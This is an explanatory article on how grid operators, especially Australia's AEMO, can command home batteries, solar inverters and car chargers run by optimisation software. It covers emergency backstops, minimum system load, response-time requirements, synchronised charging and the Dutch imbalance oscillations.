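# Human operator control of algorithmically managed distributed energy resources

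## Who controls home batteries, car chargers and other flexible devices

A distributed energy resource is a small generator, battery or controllable load on the local electricity network, often on a customer's premises. Examples include rooftop solar panels, home batteries, car chargers and electric water heaters. Software now runs many of them. It charges a battery when electricity is cheap and discharges it when electricity is expensive, usually to lower the owner's bill or to earn a company revenue. The people who keep the electricity system stable have a different aim. When the system is at risk, they may need to limit, stop or redirect a very large number of these devices within minutes, and human operator control is their ability to do so.

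Australia comes up often in this subject because households there adopted these devices early. One in three homes has rooftop solar, the highest rate per head in the world, according to Mehra (2026) in *Australia’s battery boom transforming the energy grid*, and home batteries are now spreading too.

### Power, energy and balance

Power is the rate at which electricity flows, and energy is the amount that flows over a period. A kettle draws about 2 kilowatts (kW), so running it for half an hour would use about 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh). A thousand kilowatts make a megawatt (MW) and a thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW), and the same prefixes apply to energy.

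Describing what a battery can do requires both its power and its stored energy. Mehra describes a Sydney house with a 13.5 kWh battery. It would last 2.7 hours at a steady 5 kW, or 13.5 hours at 1 kW. Flexible loads have a similar but more complicated trade-off between the size of a cut in demand and how long it can last. In *Navigating the Physics of Virtual Power Plants*, Almassalkhi, Hines and colleagues (2025) modelled 1,000 air conditioners on a 30 °C day. Raising the thermostats by 2 °C could cut demand by 1.5 MW for three hours, but no schedule of 2 °C increases could hold a 2 MW cut for as long, because the rooms warm up and the thermostats switch the air conditioners back on.

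Power lines store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. The grid's frequency shows whether they match. Alternating current completes 50 cycles a second in Australia and Europe and 60 in North America, and the big spinning generators on an interconnected grid all turn in step with it. When consumption exceeds generation, the shortfall is drawn from the energy of the spinning machines, which slows them down and lowers the frequency across the whole system. Too much generation raises it. If the frequency drifts far enough, protective equipment automatically starts disconnecting customers or generators.

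Voltage varies more locally than frequency. It rises on a street where many homes export solar power at noon, and it falls where many cars charge at once. A suburb can therefore have a voltage problem even when the frequency is normal.

A system operator keeps supply and demand in balance across a whole grid by forecasting demand, scheduling generation, holding reserves and giving orders when something fails. In Australia this is AEMO, the Australian Energy Market Operator. Below, "the operator" means the person on duty in its control room. A distribution network operator runs the local wires, watches for voltage problems and overloaded transformers, and usually passes the system operator's orders on towards devices.

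The operator most closely watches operational demand, which is the demand left for large power stations and other centrally visible plant after small-scale generation has met part of consumption. AEMO's *2026 Electricity Statement of Opportunities* (2026) distinguishes it from underlying demand, which is everything consumers use, whatever the source. A house that uses 3 kW at noon while its rooftop panels generate 5 kW lowers operational demand by 2 kW. The control-room figure therefore includes the net effect of millions of panels and batteries, and the operator cannot tell from the total which devices changed their output or consumption, or why.

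### How an operator commands a power station

Suppose a system operator needs another 100 MW from a gas-fired station whose owner has already offered its output to the market. The operator's software computes a target for each unit, every five minutes in eastern Australia, and sends it to the station electronically. The plant's controls raise the output, and metering shows the operator the result within seconds. If output doesn't rise, the operator can telephone the station, where someone is assigned to answer.

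Almassalkhi and Hines's article describes two faster mechanisms that work underneath. A governor on each machine changes its output in proportion to the frequency error, and a slower central signal then corrects any remaining error. The operator knows in advance what output such a plant can reach, how long it can hold that output, and how fast it can get there in megawatts per second. By the article's estimate, about 90 per cent of the flexibility in power systems still comes from plants like this.

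### One battery, several controllers

More than one party can control a home battery. Mehra describes a Sydney owner who bought a Tesla Powerwall and then joined a virtual power plant, a fleet of distributed devices that software coordinates to act like one power station. His electricity retailer now automatically decides when to charge the battery and when to sell its power, but he can override those decisions. In 2025 he earned nearly A$800 from exports.

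There are usually more than these two parties. The battery's manufacturer, or its technology provider, uses servers called a manufacturer platform to monitor and command the devices the manufacturer has sold. An aggregator, often the retailer itself but sometimes a separate company, controls many customers' devices and sells their combined response. The distribution network operator sets the conditions on which the house may connect and how much it may export. In some places it does this through an operating envelope, a pair of import and export limits that can change through the day. The system operator generally has no direct connection to the battery, so its order must go through one or more of the other parties.

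Programmes that control the same home battery can conflict. Synergy, the state-owned electricity retailer in Western Australia, says in *Battery Rewards* that its programme of the same name will "remotely monitor and control your battery storage system" at times of peak demand. Customers cannot combine it with another virtual power plant because, Synergy says, both programmes would probably need to manage the battery at the same time.

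AEMO's *Project Symphony aggregates its first package of residentially generated energy* lists the roles in a Western Australian pilot: Western Power, the local network company, was the distribution system operator, Synergy was the aggregator and AEMO was the market operator. pv magazine Australia's *Market advancing VPP goes live in Western Australia* (2022) describes the sequence. Western Power gave Synergy what it needed to prepare a market submission to AEMO. AEMO sent back dispatch instructions, and Synergy met them by switching customers' devices from consuming to generating while Western Power monitored the network. Connecting the platforms took seven organisations in five time zones and 20 integration tests over five days.

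Other countries divide the roles differently. *Virtual Power Plants and Distributed Energy Resource Management Systems* (Padullaparti, 2025) describes three options. Aggregators can deal directly with the system operator, which then has little information about the local network. They can go through the distribution network operator, which then needs market skills it may lack. The two operators can also share the job, which requires more complicated rules. *Cross-Atlantic Research Agenda for Scalable Grid Architectures and Distributed Flexibility* (Almassalkhi, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) finds that distribution operators have clearer mandates in Denmark than in the United States, where state regulation has produced many utilities with different protocols and patchy access to data.

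### A day under an optimiser

The software that decides when a device charges, discharges or runs is its optimiser. An invented but ordinary day shows what it does.

At midnight, the optimiser for a 13.5 kWh battery collects weather and price forecasts and the household's recent consumption. Noon is forecast to be sunny, with electricity at 5 cents a kWh, rising to 40 cents between six and eight in the evening. The optimiser therefore schedules the battery to discharge overnight to make room, charge from late morning, and hold its charge to sell in the evening, while keeping a reserve in case of a blackout. Buying 10 kWh at noon costs 50 cents. If a tenth is lost in charging and discharging, the remaining 9 kWh sell for A$3.60, leaving the owner A$3.10 better off.

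Then conditions depart from the forecast. Cloud arrives at two o'clock, so the battery is only two-thirds full by four. Someone comes home and turns on the air conditioning. At half past five, the price forecast for seven o'clock jumps, and the optimiser changes its schedule to discharge the remaining energy at seven instead of six. The owner gains a little, but if many optimisers use the same price forecast, a block of supply reaches the operator an hour late.

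The simplest optimisers follow fixed rules, such as storing surplus solar power, discharging whenever the house would otherwise draw from the grid, and never charging between 4 and 9 p.m. They need no forecast, and anyone can predict what they will do.

Model predictive control is the formal version of the day just described. The controller plans over a window of time, carries out only the first part of the plan, then moves the window forward and plans again with fresh data. Bahwal, Kosut and Sankar (2026), in *Forecast and Model Predictive Control of Distributed Energy Resource Aggregators*, apply it to whole fleets, treating each as one large battery:

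x(t+1) = αx(t) − βp(t), with |x(t)| ≤ C and −η⁻ ≤ p(t) ≤ η⁺

Here x is the fleet's stored energy relative to its normal state, p is the power it delivers, β is the length of a time step, and α is the share of stored energy that survives from one step to the next. C caps the energy and the two η terms cap the power in each direction. A fleet of air conditioners fits the same equation, because p measures the departure from usual consumption, so an air conditioner that draws less than usual "supplies" power. At each round the controller looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty over the window. It pays one penalty for straying from the normal state of charge, another for abrupt changes in power, and a third for missing the demand it is supposed to follow. (A home battery's optimiser would put the electricity bill in their place.)

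Bahwal and colleagues tested this in simulation against a year of Californian demand data. With a simple linear forecast and a 24-hour window, the mean squared tracking error was 0.41 when the controller replanned every 15 minutes, 0.75 when it replanned hourly and 1.09 when it replanned every three hours. With replanning fixed at 15 minutes, lengthening the window from half an hour to a full day reduced the error only from 0.62 to 0.41. In this set-up, replanning more often reduced the error more than planning further ahead. The study covers control of the fleet as a whole, but not how each device would carry out its share.

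Reinforcement learning software tries actions, receives a score such as money saved, and gradually adjusts its policy towards actions that scored well. Designers usually train it in a simulator, since its early mistakes would raise bills and leave a real household short of hot water. The learned policy can exploit patterns that nobody wrote down, which also makes it harder to predict what it will do in a rare emergency.

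Almost every home battery on sale comes with fixed rules. Forecast-and-replan methods are also used commercially, particularly for households on variable prices, while reinforcement learning for home devices is still mainly a research subject. Vendors publish little about what runs inside their products, so this line between commercial use and research is approximate.

### What counts as control

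A fleet is controllable when an authorised person can see it, change what it does in time, and confirm that it has changed. Any of these abilities can fail separately.

Network operators have difficulty monitoring these devices because they don't receive the most detailed data. In their cross-Atlantic paper, Almassalkhi and colleagues note that distribution networks historically had sensors at the substation and a few along the lines, and otherwise relied on monthly meter readings. Smart meters now take readings every 1 to 15 minutes. Sensors in the devices themselves can take thousands of measurements a second, but this data goes to manufacturers and service providers.

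Whether flexible devices can respond in time depends on the problem. A fleet of air conditioners takes minutes to respond, according to the 2025 article by Almassalkhi and colleagues, because each thermostat has to receive the schedule and act on it. They suggest starting five or ten minutes early. That works for a predictable evening peak but doesn't help when a large generator trips without warning.

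Many virtual power plants broadcast one command to every device at once. According to the same article, such a plant generally cannot verify individual responses or estimate the fleet's total power in real time, because every device would have to report its power continuously. Its operators rely on predictions instead. A meter shows within seconds when a gas-fired power station fails to follow a command, but a home battery's failure may go unnoticed until someone reads the data the next day.

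Controlling a device is different from owning it. The Sydney householder owns his battery outright but lets a retailer run it. Renew Economy's *Western Australia to splash $35m on virtual power plant pilot* notes that Western Power and Synergy are both state-owned. The batteries in the pilot's suburb were in private homes, though, and the state needed the householders' agreement to use them. The state has since begun requiring households to join a virtual power plant to get the rebate under the WA Government's *WA Residential Battery Scheme*.

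Under voluntary market response, a battery might discharge at seven in the evening because the price is high. This helps the system, and on most evenings it is enough, but the operator did not order the discharge and cannot order the battery to charge instead. Participants can also leave. American programmes that switch off appliances at peak times pay perhaps US$20 to US$100 a year, the 2025 article reports, and uncomfortable customers may quit in large numbers. Some governments therefore also want an emergency backstop, a last-resort power to reduce the output of distributed generation whatever the price.

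### How large the fleets are in 2026

Australia's federal subsidy programme for home batteries passed 500,000 installations in August 2026, with a total of 14,000 MWh of storage, according to Mehra, who puts the whole United States at 9,000 MWh. *Deniers and delayers* (Vorrath, 2026) reported that the programme had passed 600,000 installations by 9 November. Australia also has 28.3 GW of rooftop solar.

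Much less of this is coordinated. About 24 per cent of Australian battery owners take part in a virtual power plant, according to competition-regulator data that Mehra cites, compared with the 50 per cent that AEMO expects in the long run. In one reliability assessment, AEMO counts on 5.0 GW of newly coordinated consumer devices over the coming decade. It describes this as more than nine times the present level, which implies that little over half a gigawatt is coordinated now. By comparison, the federal programme alone had added 2.4 GW of household batteries to the eastern grid by March 2026.

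American figures depend heavily on what they include. Padullaparti's 2025 slides say virtual power plants already serve 30 to 60 GW of peak demand, but this includes older programmes that switch off appliances. A better figure for actual home battery discharge comes from California, where home batteries delivered more than 580 MW on the evening of 9 September 2026, according to *Sunrun and Tesla deliver record 580MW to California grid amid heatwave* (Bonner, 2026). In Vermont, the utility Green Mountain Power drew 90 MW from storage during a July heatwave, saving its customers an estimated $6 million in one peak hour. The 90 MW came from large utility-owned batteries as well as home batteries. *GMP’s growing stored energy network delivered $6M in savings* (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026) reports 53 MW of installed home batteries.

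In Australia's most recent case, more than 7,000 home batteries discharged together to help meet peak demand during a heatwave at the start of December. *More than 7,000 home batteries orchestrated to help meet demand peak* (Parkinson, 2026) called this the biggest virtual power plant deployment to date on 2 December, though the Californian deployment was larger, so it can only be a local record. The number of batteries allows a rough estimate of their output. The federal programme's batteries average 28 kWh, and those in AEMO's figures hold about three hours of output at full power, so 7,000 of them could deliver about 65 MW. The total would be lower with smaller batteries. *Plico virtual power plant activates 2,500 home batteries to counter WA heatwave* (pv magazine Australia, 2024) reported that the Western Australian company Plico had 2,500 homes with 27 MWh between them in 2024, and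 7,000 batteries of that size would deliver about 25 MW.

The count also doesn't establish who gave the instruction, and Australian practice offers only a precedent. pv magazine Australia's *WA gets glimpse of energy future after Plico pushes switch on VPP* (2023) reported that on 30 January 2023 AEMO itself notified Plico that the grid needed extra capacity, and Plico made much of its fleet, then just over 9 MWh, available. The December 2026 fleet included several times as many homes as Plico's had two years earlier, but it was equal to little more than 1 per cent of the batteries installed under the federal programme.

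## Decide what the operator must be able to order

A home battery can help or harm the power system, depending on the hour. The operator may want it to charge at 1 p.m. on a mild, sunny Sunday and discharge at 7 p.m. on a hot weekday. An order therefore has a direction, a size in megawatts, a deadline, a duration and a location, all of which depend on the kind of problem the system has.

### Too little demand on a sunny day

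Low demand can endanger a grid because the large spinning generators that help keep it stable need enough demand to use their output. These generators steady the voltage, slow changes in frequency and help the inverters of solar farms and batteries stay stable. AEMO's *Supporting secure operation with high levels of distributed resources* (2024) explains that a certain number of them must therefore keep running, and that each has a minimum safe output. When rooftop solar already meets most of the demand, too little may remain to use that output.

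In 2024 AEMO estimated that the whole eastern grid needed at least about 4.3 GW of operational demand, or as much as 6.8 GW if unplanned outages hit lines or generators at a bad moment. The record low at the time was 10.1 GW, on 26 October 2024, when distributed solar met 58 per cent of consumption. Minimum demand had been falling by more than 1.2 GW a year. The grid's requirement also falls as suitable batteries and synchronous condensers (spinning machines that don't generate power) take over some of the work of steadying the grid.

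A single region can get into difficulty much earlier than the whole grid. On 19 October 2024, South Australia's operational demand fell to minus 205 MW because small-scale solar produced more than the state consumed, and the surplus flowed to Victoria. AEMO had to intervene there if demand fell below a threshold, which ranged from minus 520 MW, with the lines to Victoria fully available and the smallest workable set of generators running, to plus 400 MW, with several outages at once. Network failures can therefore leave demand hundreds of megawatts below the threshold without any change in the weather.

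AEMO handles these conditions with a procedure introduced in 2021 that has three levels of minimum system load (MSL). At MSL1, AEMO notifies the market and monitors the system. At MSL2, the loss of one large load, such as an aluminium smelter, would take demand below the secure minimum. AEMO then recalls lines from maintenance, switches to generators with a lower combined minimum output, orders off any plant the system doesn't need, and checks its reserves. At MSL3, demand is already below the secure minimum, or AEMO forecasts that it will be, and AEMO directs the network companies to raise demand.

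The lower levels are fairly common. AEMO's *2026 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2026) lists 21 MSL1 and six MSL2 conditions in South Australia, and three MSL1 conditions in Victoria, between 1 November 2025 and 10 April 2026. It lists no MSL3 condition for the period.

The emergency backstop is reserved for MSL3, after other options have run out. By then, very low prices should have led large wind and solar farms to shut themselves down, and AEMO should have directed large batteries to absorb what they can. South Australia has required a backstop on new solar systems since 2020. In November 2022, severe weather cut the state off from the rest of the grid for a week, and the operators used the backstop almost every day. AEMO projected in 2024 that by October 2025 a rare combination of outages could require about 860 MW of backstop in South Australia, 960 MW in Victoria, 640 MW in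 Queensland and 400 MW in New South Wales.

Without a backstop, two cruder methods remain. A distribution network operator can raise the voltage on its lines until solar inverters switch themselves off. South Australia has relied on this twice, but it can damage customers' equipment. The network operator can also disconnect whole feeders, the local lines that each serve many streets, when they are sending power back to the main grid. If the customers on a feeder consume 5 MW and generate 6 MW, disconnecting it raises operational demand by only 1 MW, and all of them lose supply.

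### Why the response time is 15 minutes, or 60

AEMO distinguishes between a satisfactory system, in which frequency, voltage and power flows are within their limits, and a secure one, which would also survive the next foreseeable fault. After a large load or a line trips, the system may be satisfactory again while one more failure could still start a cascade. Australia's electricity rules give AEMO 30 minutes to make the system secure again. If it takes longer, AEMO must review the event as an incident.

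The limit reduces the chance that a second fault occurs while the system can't withstand it. If serious faults struck a region at random once every ten days on average (an invented rate), the chance of one in a given half hour would be about 0.2 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent over a six-hour afternoon. Faults come in clusters during a storm or bushfire, so the risk can be much higher when the system is already weak.

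AEMO's *Learnings from industry implementation of emergency backstop mechanisms for distributed resources* (2025) derives the required speed of the backstop from this 30-minute limit. Control room staff need part of that time to find out what has happened and decide what to do, which leaves about 15 minutes for the devices to respond. Many fleets can't respond that quickly yet, and some manufacturers' devices have taken one to three hours. AEMO therefore suggests 60 minutes as a practical first target, counted from when the distribution network operator activates the mechanism.

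A 60-minute response doesn't satisfy a 30-minute rule, so the operator also needs something faster. AEMO's example is a large battery, prepared in advance. The battery must keep room to absorb surplus power, which restricts how its owner can trade, and AEMO expects consumers to bear some of the cost.

A slow backstop can also mean more curtailment. If solar can respond within 15 minutes, the operator can wait and see whether the smelter trips, but if it takes an hour, the operator may have to cut solar beforehand, including on days when nothing goes wrong. Householders who dislike curtailment therefore have a reason to want a fast backstop.

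### Peaks, sudden losses, local overloads and restarts

When supply runs short at the peak, the operator instead wants cars and water heaters to stop drawing power and batteries to discharge. Forecasts usually predict the shortage hours ahead, so a response within about ten minutes is generally fast enough.

Duration is harder to meet, because a shortfall can outlast the batteries. According to AEMO's 2026 reliability forecast, a region that only just meets the reliability standard would have a large shortfall about once in five years, lasting nine hours and averaging a tenth of the region's average demand. The federal programme's household batteries on the eastern grid, which totalled 2.4 GW and 7.4 GWh in March 2026, would be empty after about three hours at full power. Over nine hours, they could supply only about 0.8 GW, even if every battery started full. A requirement for the peak must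 therefore specify hours as well as megawatts. It should also let the operator forbid charging, since a battery that recharges at seven in the evening adds to the shortfall. The devices generally need to be in the region that is short, because the lines from neighbouring regions may already be full.

AEMO expects about 1,085 MW of demand response across the eastern grid during supply emergencies in the summer of 2026–27. It's hard to know how firm that is. The estimate for New South Wales fell from 350 MW to 190 MW in a year, partly because such emergencies are too rare to provide much data.

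When plant or lines are suddenly lost, the frequency starts to change at once, which leaves no time for a human order. Batteries and generators must respond automatically, within about a second for the fastest service that AEMO buys. Together they need enough power to cover the largest single loss that AEMO plans for, and they must hold it until slower plant takes over. They can be in different regions as long as the lines between them can carry the extra flow. The operator must arrange this reserve beforehand and then make the system secure again within the 30 minutes. AEMO's 2026 risk review found that a significant share of large batteries responded late after a nearby fault disturbed the voltage, taking half a second to a second to start helping.

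Rooftop solar can increase the generation lost when a power station trips, because a fault on a transmission line may cause many inverters to switch off at the same moment. In South Australia, AEMO sometimes has to plan for this combined loss, and it may order rooftop solar to reduce its output in advance so that reserves can cover the loss.

Data centres create the opposite problem, because they tend to switch to backup supplies when the voltage dips. AEMO estimates that by 2030 a single fault near Sydney could disconnect about 1,500 MW of data-centre load if new sites don't have to stay connected during such dips. Other devices would then have to cut generation or increase consumption within seconds.

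When a local network is overloaded, the distribution network operator needs to give a much smaller and more precise order. Suppose 100 homes export 5 kW each at noon through a transformer that can carry 315 kW, overloading it by 185 kW. Limiting each home's exports to 3.15 kW removes the overload, but an equal cut two streets away would not help. On a winter evening, when cars are charging, the limit would apply to imports instead. Transformers take time to overheat, so a response within minutes is usually fast enough. The limit may last a few hours.

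Many Australian networks imposed fixed export limits on solar customers. AEMO's 2024 report describes these as too strict in some places and too lax in others, and some networks have begun to offer operating envelopes instead.

Rooftop solar makes it harder to restart the grid after a blackout. Engineers begin with a few power stations that can start without outside supply, then gradually reconnect lines, other generators and customers. The first stations need a steady block of demand, and coal units need a large one. Engineers might reconnect a suburb expecting 20 MW of load, but its panels could switch back on and cancel most of it. AEMO warns in the risk review that if existing ways of managing solar fail during a restart, there may not be enough demand to proceed until night. It also says the effect of home batteries is unknown.

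During a restart, the operator must be able to order devices to stay off, or at least hold steady, perhaps for hours, on the feeders that engineers are restoring. This order may have to work when home internet routers have no power and mobile towers are failing, so an instruction already stored in the device is probably safer than one sent over the internet.

### Zero export and zero generation

A backstop can cut solar output by ordering either zero export or zero generation. The house in the earlier example uses 3 kW at noon while its panels produce 5 kW. Under zero export, the inverter reduces its output to 3 kW, and operational demand rises by 2 kW. Under zero generation, the panels produce nothing and the house draws 3 kW from the grid, so operational demand rises by 5 kW. Either order costs the household its export payment, but zero generation also makes it buy power that its panels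 could have supplied.

AEMO's 2025 report recommends that schemes that normally stop at zero export should also be able to cut generation to zero in extreme conditions. Without that ability, the operator's next step is to raise the voltage or disconnect feeders. AEMO's 2024 definition also includes remote disconnection, partly because an inverter producing nothing is still connected, and its controls could interact badly with others.

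Under zero export, a home battery can absorb the surplus and let the panels keep running until it is full. Under zero generation, an optimiser that follows the usual rule of avoiding grid purchases will discharge the battery to supply the house, so operational demand rises by only 2 kW, the same as under zero export. AEMO says only that sites with batteries need special consideration. A usable order for these homes has to set a limit for the whole site or also tell the battery what to do.

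### A requirement for 200 megawatts

Consider an invented region that has lost its lines to its neighbours. Customers consume 2,400 MW, including 400 MW at a smelter, and rooftop solar produces 1,500 MW. Operational demand is therefore 900 MW. The region needs 700 MW to keep its essential generators running, so it is above the minimum, but only as long as the smelter keeps working. That is MSL2. Then the smelter trips, and consumption falls to 2,000 MW:

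operational demand = 2,000 − 1,500 = 500 MW

shortfall = 700 − 500 = 200 MW

The operator now has 30 minutes to cut solar output or increase consumption by 200 MW. Zero export will be enough if the homes under control are together exporting at least 200 MW.

A curtailment rule should specify the delivered response, which is the change in megawatts that an order produces within a stated time. A rule that only required "200 MW of curtailment" would be almost useless, because a company could meet it by enrolling panels with a combined rating of 200 MW. Few of those panels would be at full output when the order came, and some would not respond. AEMO estimates that only about 50 to 68 per cent of the devices covered by a backstop rule might respond to a mass order.

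AEMO lists what a backstop specification should contain but gives numbers for only a few items. In the table, the 15-minute and 60-minute targets and the gradual reduction after lost communication follow AEMO. The other values are illustrative, and a real region would have to derive its own.

| Item | Requirement | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Megawatts | Raise operational demand inside the region by at least 200 MW on a clear spring day around noon | Compare metered demand with an estimate of demand without the order |
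| Time to respond | Reach 200 MW within 15 minutes of the distribution network operator's signal; as a first stage, within 60 minutes | Command the whole fleet at once and time it |
| Time sustained | Hold at least 200 MW for four hours, or until the operator releases the fleet | Take the lowest five-minute average during the order |
| Forecast accuracy | Update the estimate of available megawatts every five minutes; deliver no less than 90 per cent of it | Compare the last estimate before the order with the delivered response |
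| Visibility | Show the operator the total response within five minutes; identify the sites that failed within three days | Check the control-room display against meter data |
| Lost communication | Reduce a site's exports to a stored limit over 30 to 60 minutes after it loses contact | Cut the connection at a sample of sites |
| Return to service | Release the fleet in steps over 30 minutes; restore 99 per cent of sites by the end of the next day | Count the sites that are generating normally again |

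The forecast allowance reduces how much the operator can count on. If the fleet may deliver 10 per cent less than the estimate, the display must show at least 222 MW before the operator can rely on 200 MW.

The fleet's response time affects how much battery storage the region needs. If the control room takes 15 minutes to issue the order and the fleet has no useful effect until 60 minutes after that, the region stays 200 MW short until 75 minutes after the smelter trips. To meet the 30-minute rule, a large battery would have to absorb 200 MW for the remaining 45 minutes, which takes 150 MWh of empty capacity. A fleet that responds within 15 minutes of the order would meet the rule without that battery.

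Four hours is a cautious duration. Demand on the Australian mainland is usually lowest between one and three in the afternoon, and South Australia's solar curtailment on 15 February 2024 lasted 100 minutes. The amount needed will also shrink as the sun gets lower.

If the internet fails when supply is short, the rule for lost communication would cut exports that the system needs. AEMO recognises this risk and asks for a high degree of transparency about how devices will behave, so that the operator at least knows what to expect.

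Return to service needs a rule because 200 MW of solar coming back at once would recreate the original disturbance. The rule also matters to owners, who may not notice for weeks that their panels are still off. The 99 per cent figure is realistic for newer equipment. After a South Australian drill in August 2024, 99.94 per cent of curtailed sites on the state's newer control system were exporting normally by the next day, compared with 98.76 per cent on the older system.

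### Whether batteries and prices make the backstop unnecessary

The main argument against compulsory curtailment is that surplus solar power is useful. Batteries, water heaters and cars could use it at noon if their owners had a reason to charge or heat then. Home batteries are spreading quickly, and data centres consume power day and night. If demand is dangerously low at one o'clock, it may be better to pay people to use electricity at that hour than to curtail solar output.

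Related proposals already exist in Australia. The Clean Energy Council, which represents renewable energy companies, has asked for a reserve service for minimum system load. The Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the market's rules, opened consultation on the idea in July with *Minimum system load governance and market arrangements* (2026). The paper also covers the Reliability Panel's proposal for a minimum system load framework and a floor price.

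There are also reasons to think the emergencies will be rare. The Australian Energy Council (2026), which represents generators and retailers, says the risk AEMO has identified in Queensland from 2026–27 involves certain low-probability events. In South Australia, a new interconnector to New South Wales should make low-demand events less frequent, according to a Modo Energy analysis reported in Energy-Storage.news' *Grid security trumps battery storage economics as AEMO directs Torrens Island operations*.

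AEMO accepts much of this. In its 2024 report, it calls for more storage, more flexible demand and better market incentives, and expects operators to use the backstop less often as a result. But it argues that these measures don't remove the need for a backstop, because extreme lows can still occur during outages, even in a mature market, and the operator then needs something they can order. A backstop may also have uses that a midday price doesn't cover, such as containing a cyberattack or helping with a restart.

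The 2026 forecasts partly support both sides. AEMO still expects minimum operational demand to decline in every mainland region on the eastern grid, but more slowly than it previously forecast, because data centres, electrification and battery charging are adding to daytime demand. In 2024 it warned that demand across the whole eastern grid could fall below 4.3 GW by 2027, which would make the backstop necessary even with no outages, but that date now looks too early.

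Batteries have offset only part of the fall in minimum demand caused by distributed solar. On average, each megawatt of solar lowers minimum demand by 0.6 to 0.7 MW, while each megawatt of batteries raises it by only about 0.1 MW, since many batteries are already full or partly full when demand reaches its minimum. Over the past year, households on the eastern grid installed 2.5 MW of batteries for every megawatt of rooftop solar. At those rates, the batteries add back 0.25 MW, so minimum demand still falls by 0.35 to 0.45 MW for each new megawatt of solar. Offsetting the whole fall would take six or seven megawatts of batteries per megawatt of solar.

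But these averages assume that nobody coordinates the charging. If software kept the same 2.5 MW of batteries empty until early afternoon and then charged them all together, they would absorb 2.5 MW for about three hours, roughly four times what the new solar had taken away. This is the best argument against relying on curtailment, and AEMO's forecast excludes coordinated charging by design.

For now, AEMO has the stronger case on whether a backstop should exist, because most home batteries are still uncoordinated, and one that is full by 11 am can't absorb more power at 1 pm. The size of the backstop is less settled. In the 200 MW example, the capacity need not all come from solar panels. If an aggregator can show that its batteries will have empty space at the right hour, and they pass the same tests for speed, duration and visibility, the operator can count them towards the total and reduce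 the compulsory part. AEMO calculated its regional amounts in 2024, before most of the home-battery boom, so a government setting a requirement today should ask for new ones.

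## Allow for many algorithms acting at once

Coordinated charging could make a midday surplus much easier to manage, but it also makes many devices change their output at the same moment. A single car charger that starts when the cheap rate begins saves its owner money and has no noticeable effect on the grid. If several hundred thousand chargers start at once, they can move the frequency of the whole system, even when every charger is working as designed and there has been no attack.

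### Starting on the same signal

Suppose a retailer offers a cheap night rate from midnight, and 200,000 customers have set their 7 kW chargers to begin then. If every car needs charging, the extra load is:

200,000 × 7 kW = 1,400 MW

The operator can predict this load and schedule generation for it. But it arrives within seconds and many power stations take minutes to increase their output, so reserves have to fill the gap. If a generator trips during those minutes, part of the reserve meant for that failure is already in use.

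A market price or a shared weather forecast can have the same effect as a tariff. In eastern Australia the wholesale price changes every five minutes. AEMO's 2026 risk review reports that some battery aggregators change their output in a step at the start of these intervals. Large generators instead ramp gradually from one target to the next. The steps don't materially affect the frequency at today's scale, but aggregators have few obligations about how quickly they respond, and AEMO thinks this may need attention as fleets grow. A 500 MW fleet that switches from charging at full power to discharging at full power changes the balance between supply and demand by 1,000 MW.

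The simplest remedy is for each device to wait a random time before it acts. If the 200,000 chargers spread their starts evenly over 10 minutes, the load rises by 140 MW a minute. The total remains very predictable. After five minutes about 100,000 chargers should have started, with a standard deviation of √(200,000 × ½ × ½), or about 224 chargers (1.6 MW). This works only if each charger draws its delay independently. If a manufacturer's software gave every charger the same random seed, they could all draw the same delay and start together.

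Britain's Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require a random delay in new home and workplace chargers. The default maximum delay is 600 seconds, which can be raised remotely to 1,800 seconds. The owner can cancel the delay. With a maximum of 1,800 seconds, the load in the example would rise by about 47 MW a minute.

The delay affects drivers little. An average wait of five minutes postpones about 0.6 kWh of charging, which a car that stays plugged in all night can make up. If the charger also stops five minutes late, it uses 0.6 kWh at the day rate, which costs an extra 12 pence if the rates differ by 20 pence a kWh. The delay could matter more to the operator in an emergency. If it applied to an order to stop charging, half the load would still be there after five minutes, so emergency orders have to bypass it.

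A random delay also doesn't reduce the total load. After 10 minutes all 1,400 MW has arrived, and a transformer that supplies 20 of the cars carries an extra 140 kW for hours. Preventing that requires a limit on each group of devices. Almassalkhi and colleagues (2025) describe a trial in which the American company EnergyHub managed about 60 electric cars this way in March 2025. Every 15 minutes the software made a new charging plan, meant to have each car ready by its owner's departure time and keep each group's total near its limit. The software could exceed the limit to meet drivers' needs, so this method is a weak safeguard for equipment already close to overload.

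Ramp limits suit batteries that follow prices. If a home battery must take five minutes to go from charging at 5 kW to discharging at 5 kW, its owner gives up about 0.42 kWh of net sales compared with an instant change. That energy is worth 12.5 cents at 30 cents a kWh, but more than A$8 in a rare price spike of A$20 a kWh. Owners therefore have the strongest reason to avoid a voluntary limit during a spike, when the most batteries are likely to respond.

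### Overshoot in the Netherlands

Dutch electricity traders can earn money by helping balance the grid without an order from the system operator, TenneT. They normally have to match their purchases and sales in every 15-minute period. But if the country is short of power, a trader that supplies more than it scheduled can receive a high price for the excess. The Staatscourant (2022), the Dutch government gazette, describes this "passive balancing" as an important part of the market.

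To make it possible, TenneT publishes how much balancing power it is using and at what price. According to TenneT's *Balance delta* page, the figures are updated once a minute and run a few minutes behind events. Home batteries respond to this market too. RVO (2025), the Dutch enterprise agency, reports that trading on the imbalance is the most common way of earning money that home-battery suppliers offer, and was the only one of the three on offer that paid for the battery at current prices.

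Each trader can see the published shortage but not how many others are about to respond to it. Suppose the country is short by 300 MW, and all the responding devices together supply k megawatts for every megawatt of shortage in the latest figure. Ignoring TenneT's own reserves, each round gives:

new shortage = 300 − k × last published shortage

If k is 0.5, the shortage goes from 300 MW to 150, then 225, then 188, and eventually settles at 200. If k is 1.5, it goes from 300 MW to a surplus of 150, then a shortage of 525, then a surplus of 488. The swings grow when k exceeds 1, until the devices reach their maximum power. Adding batteries can raise k above 1 even if every battery follows the same rule as before.

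Something like this appears to have happened in the Netherlands. TenneT's evidence is in Netbeheer Nederland's *Codewijzigingsvoorstel beperking regelsnelheid passief meeregelen*, a proposal that the Dutch network companies sent to their regulator on 26 March 2025. Between eight and ten one morning, the national imbalance swung with an amplitude of 1 GW while four large sites switched rapidly on and off. TenneT thought weather was an unlikely cause because the sites switched at the same time. The average difference between the minute-by-minute imbalance and the quarter-hour figure also rose, from about 40 MW in late 2023 to 60 MW in July and August 2024.

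TenneT says the swings are large enough to affect the frequency of the European grid. They also force it to call for both more and less power within the same 15-minute period, which makes imbalance prices less favourable to traders. RVO therefore questions how long the home-battery business model will last. But the evidence doesn't show how much home batteries contributed to the swings, and the industry groups Energie-Nederland and Energy Storage NL say it is still unclear who is causing them.

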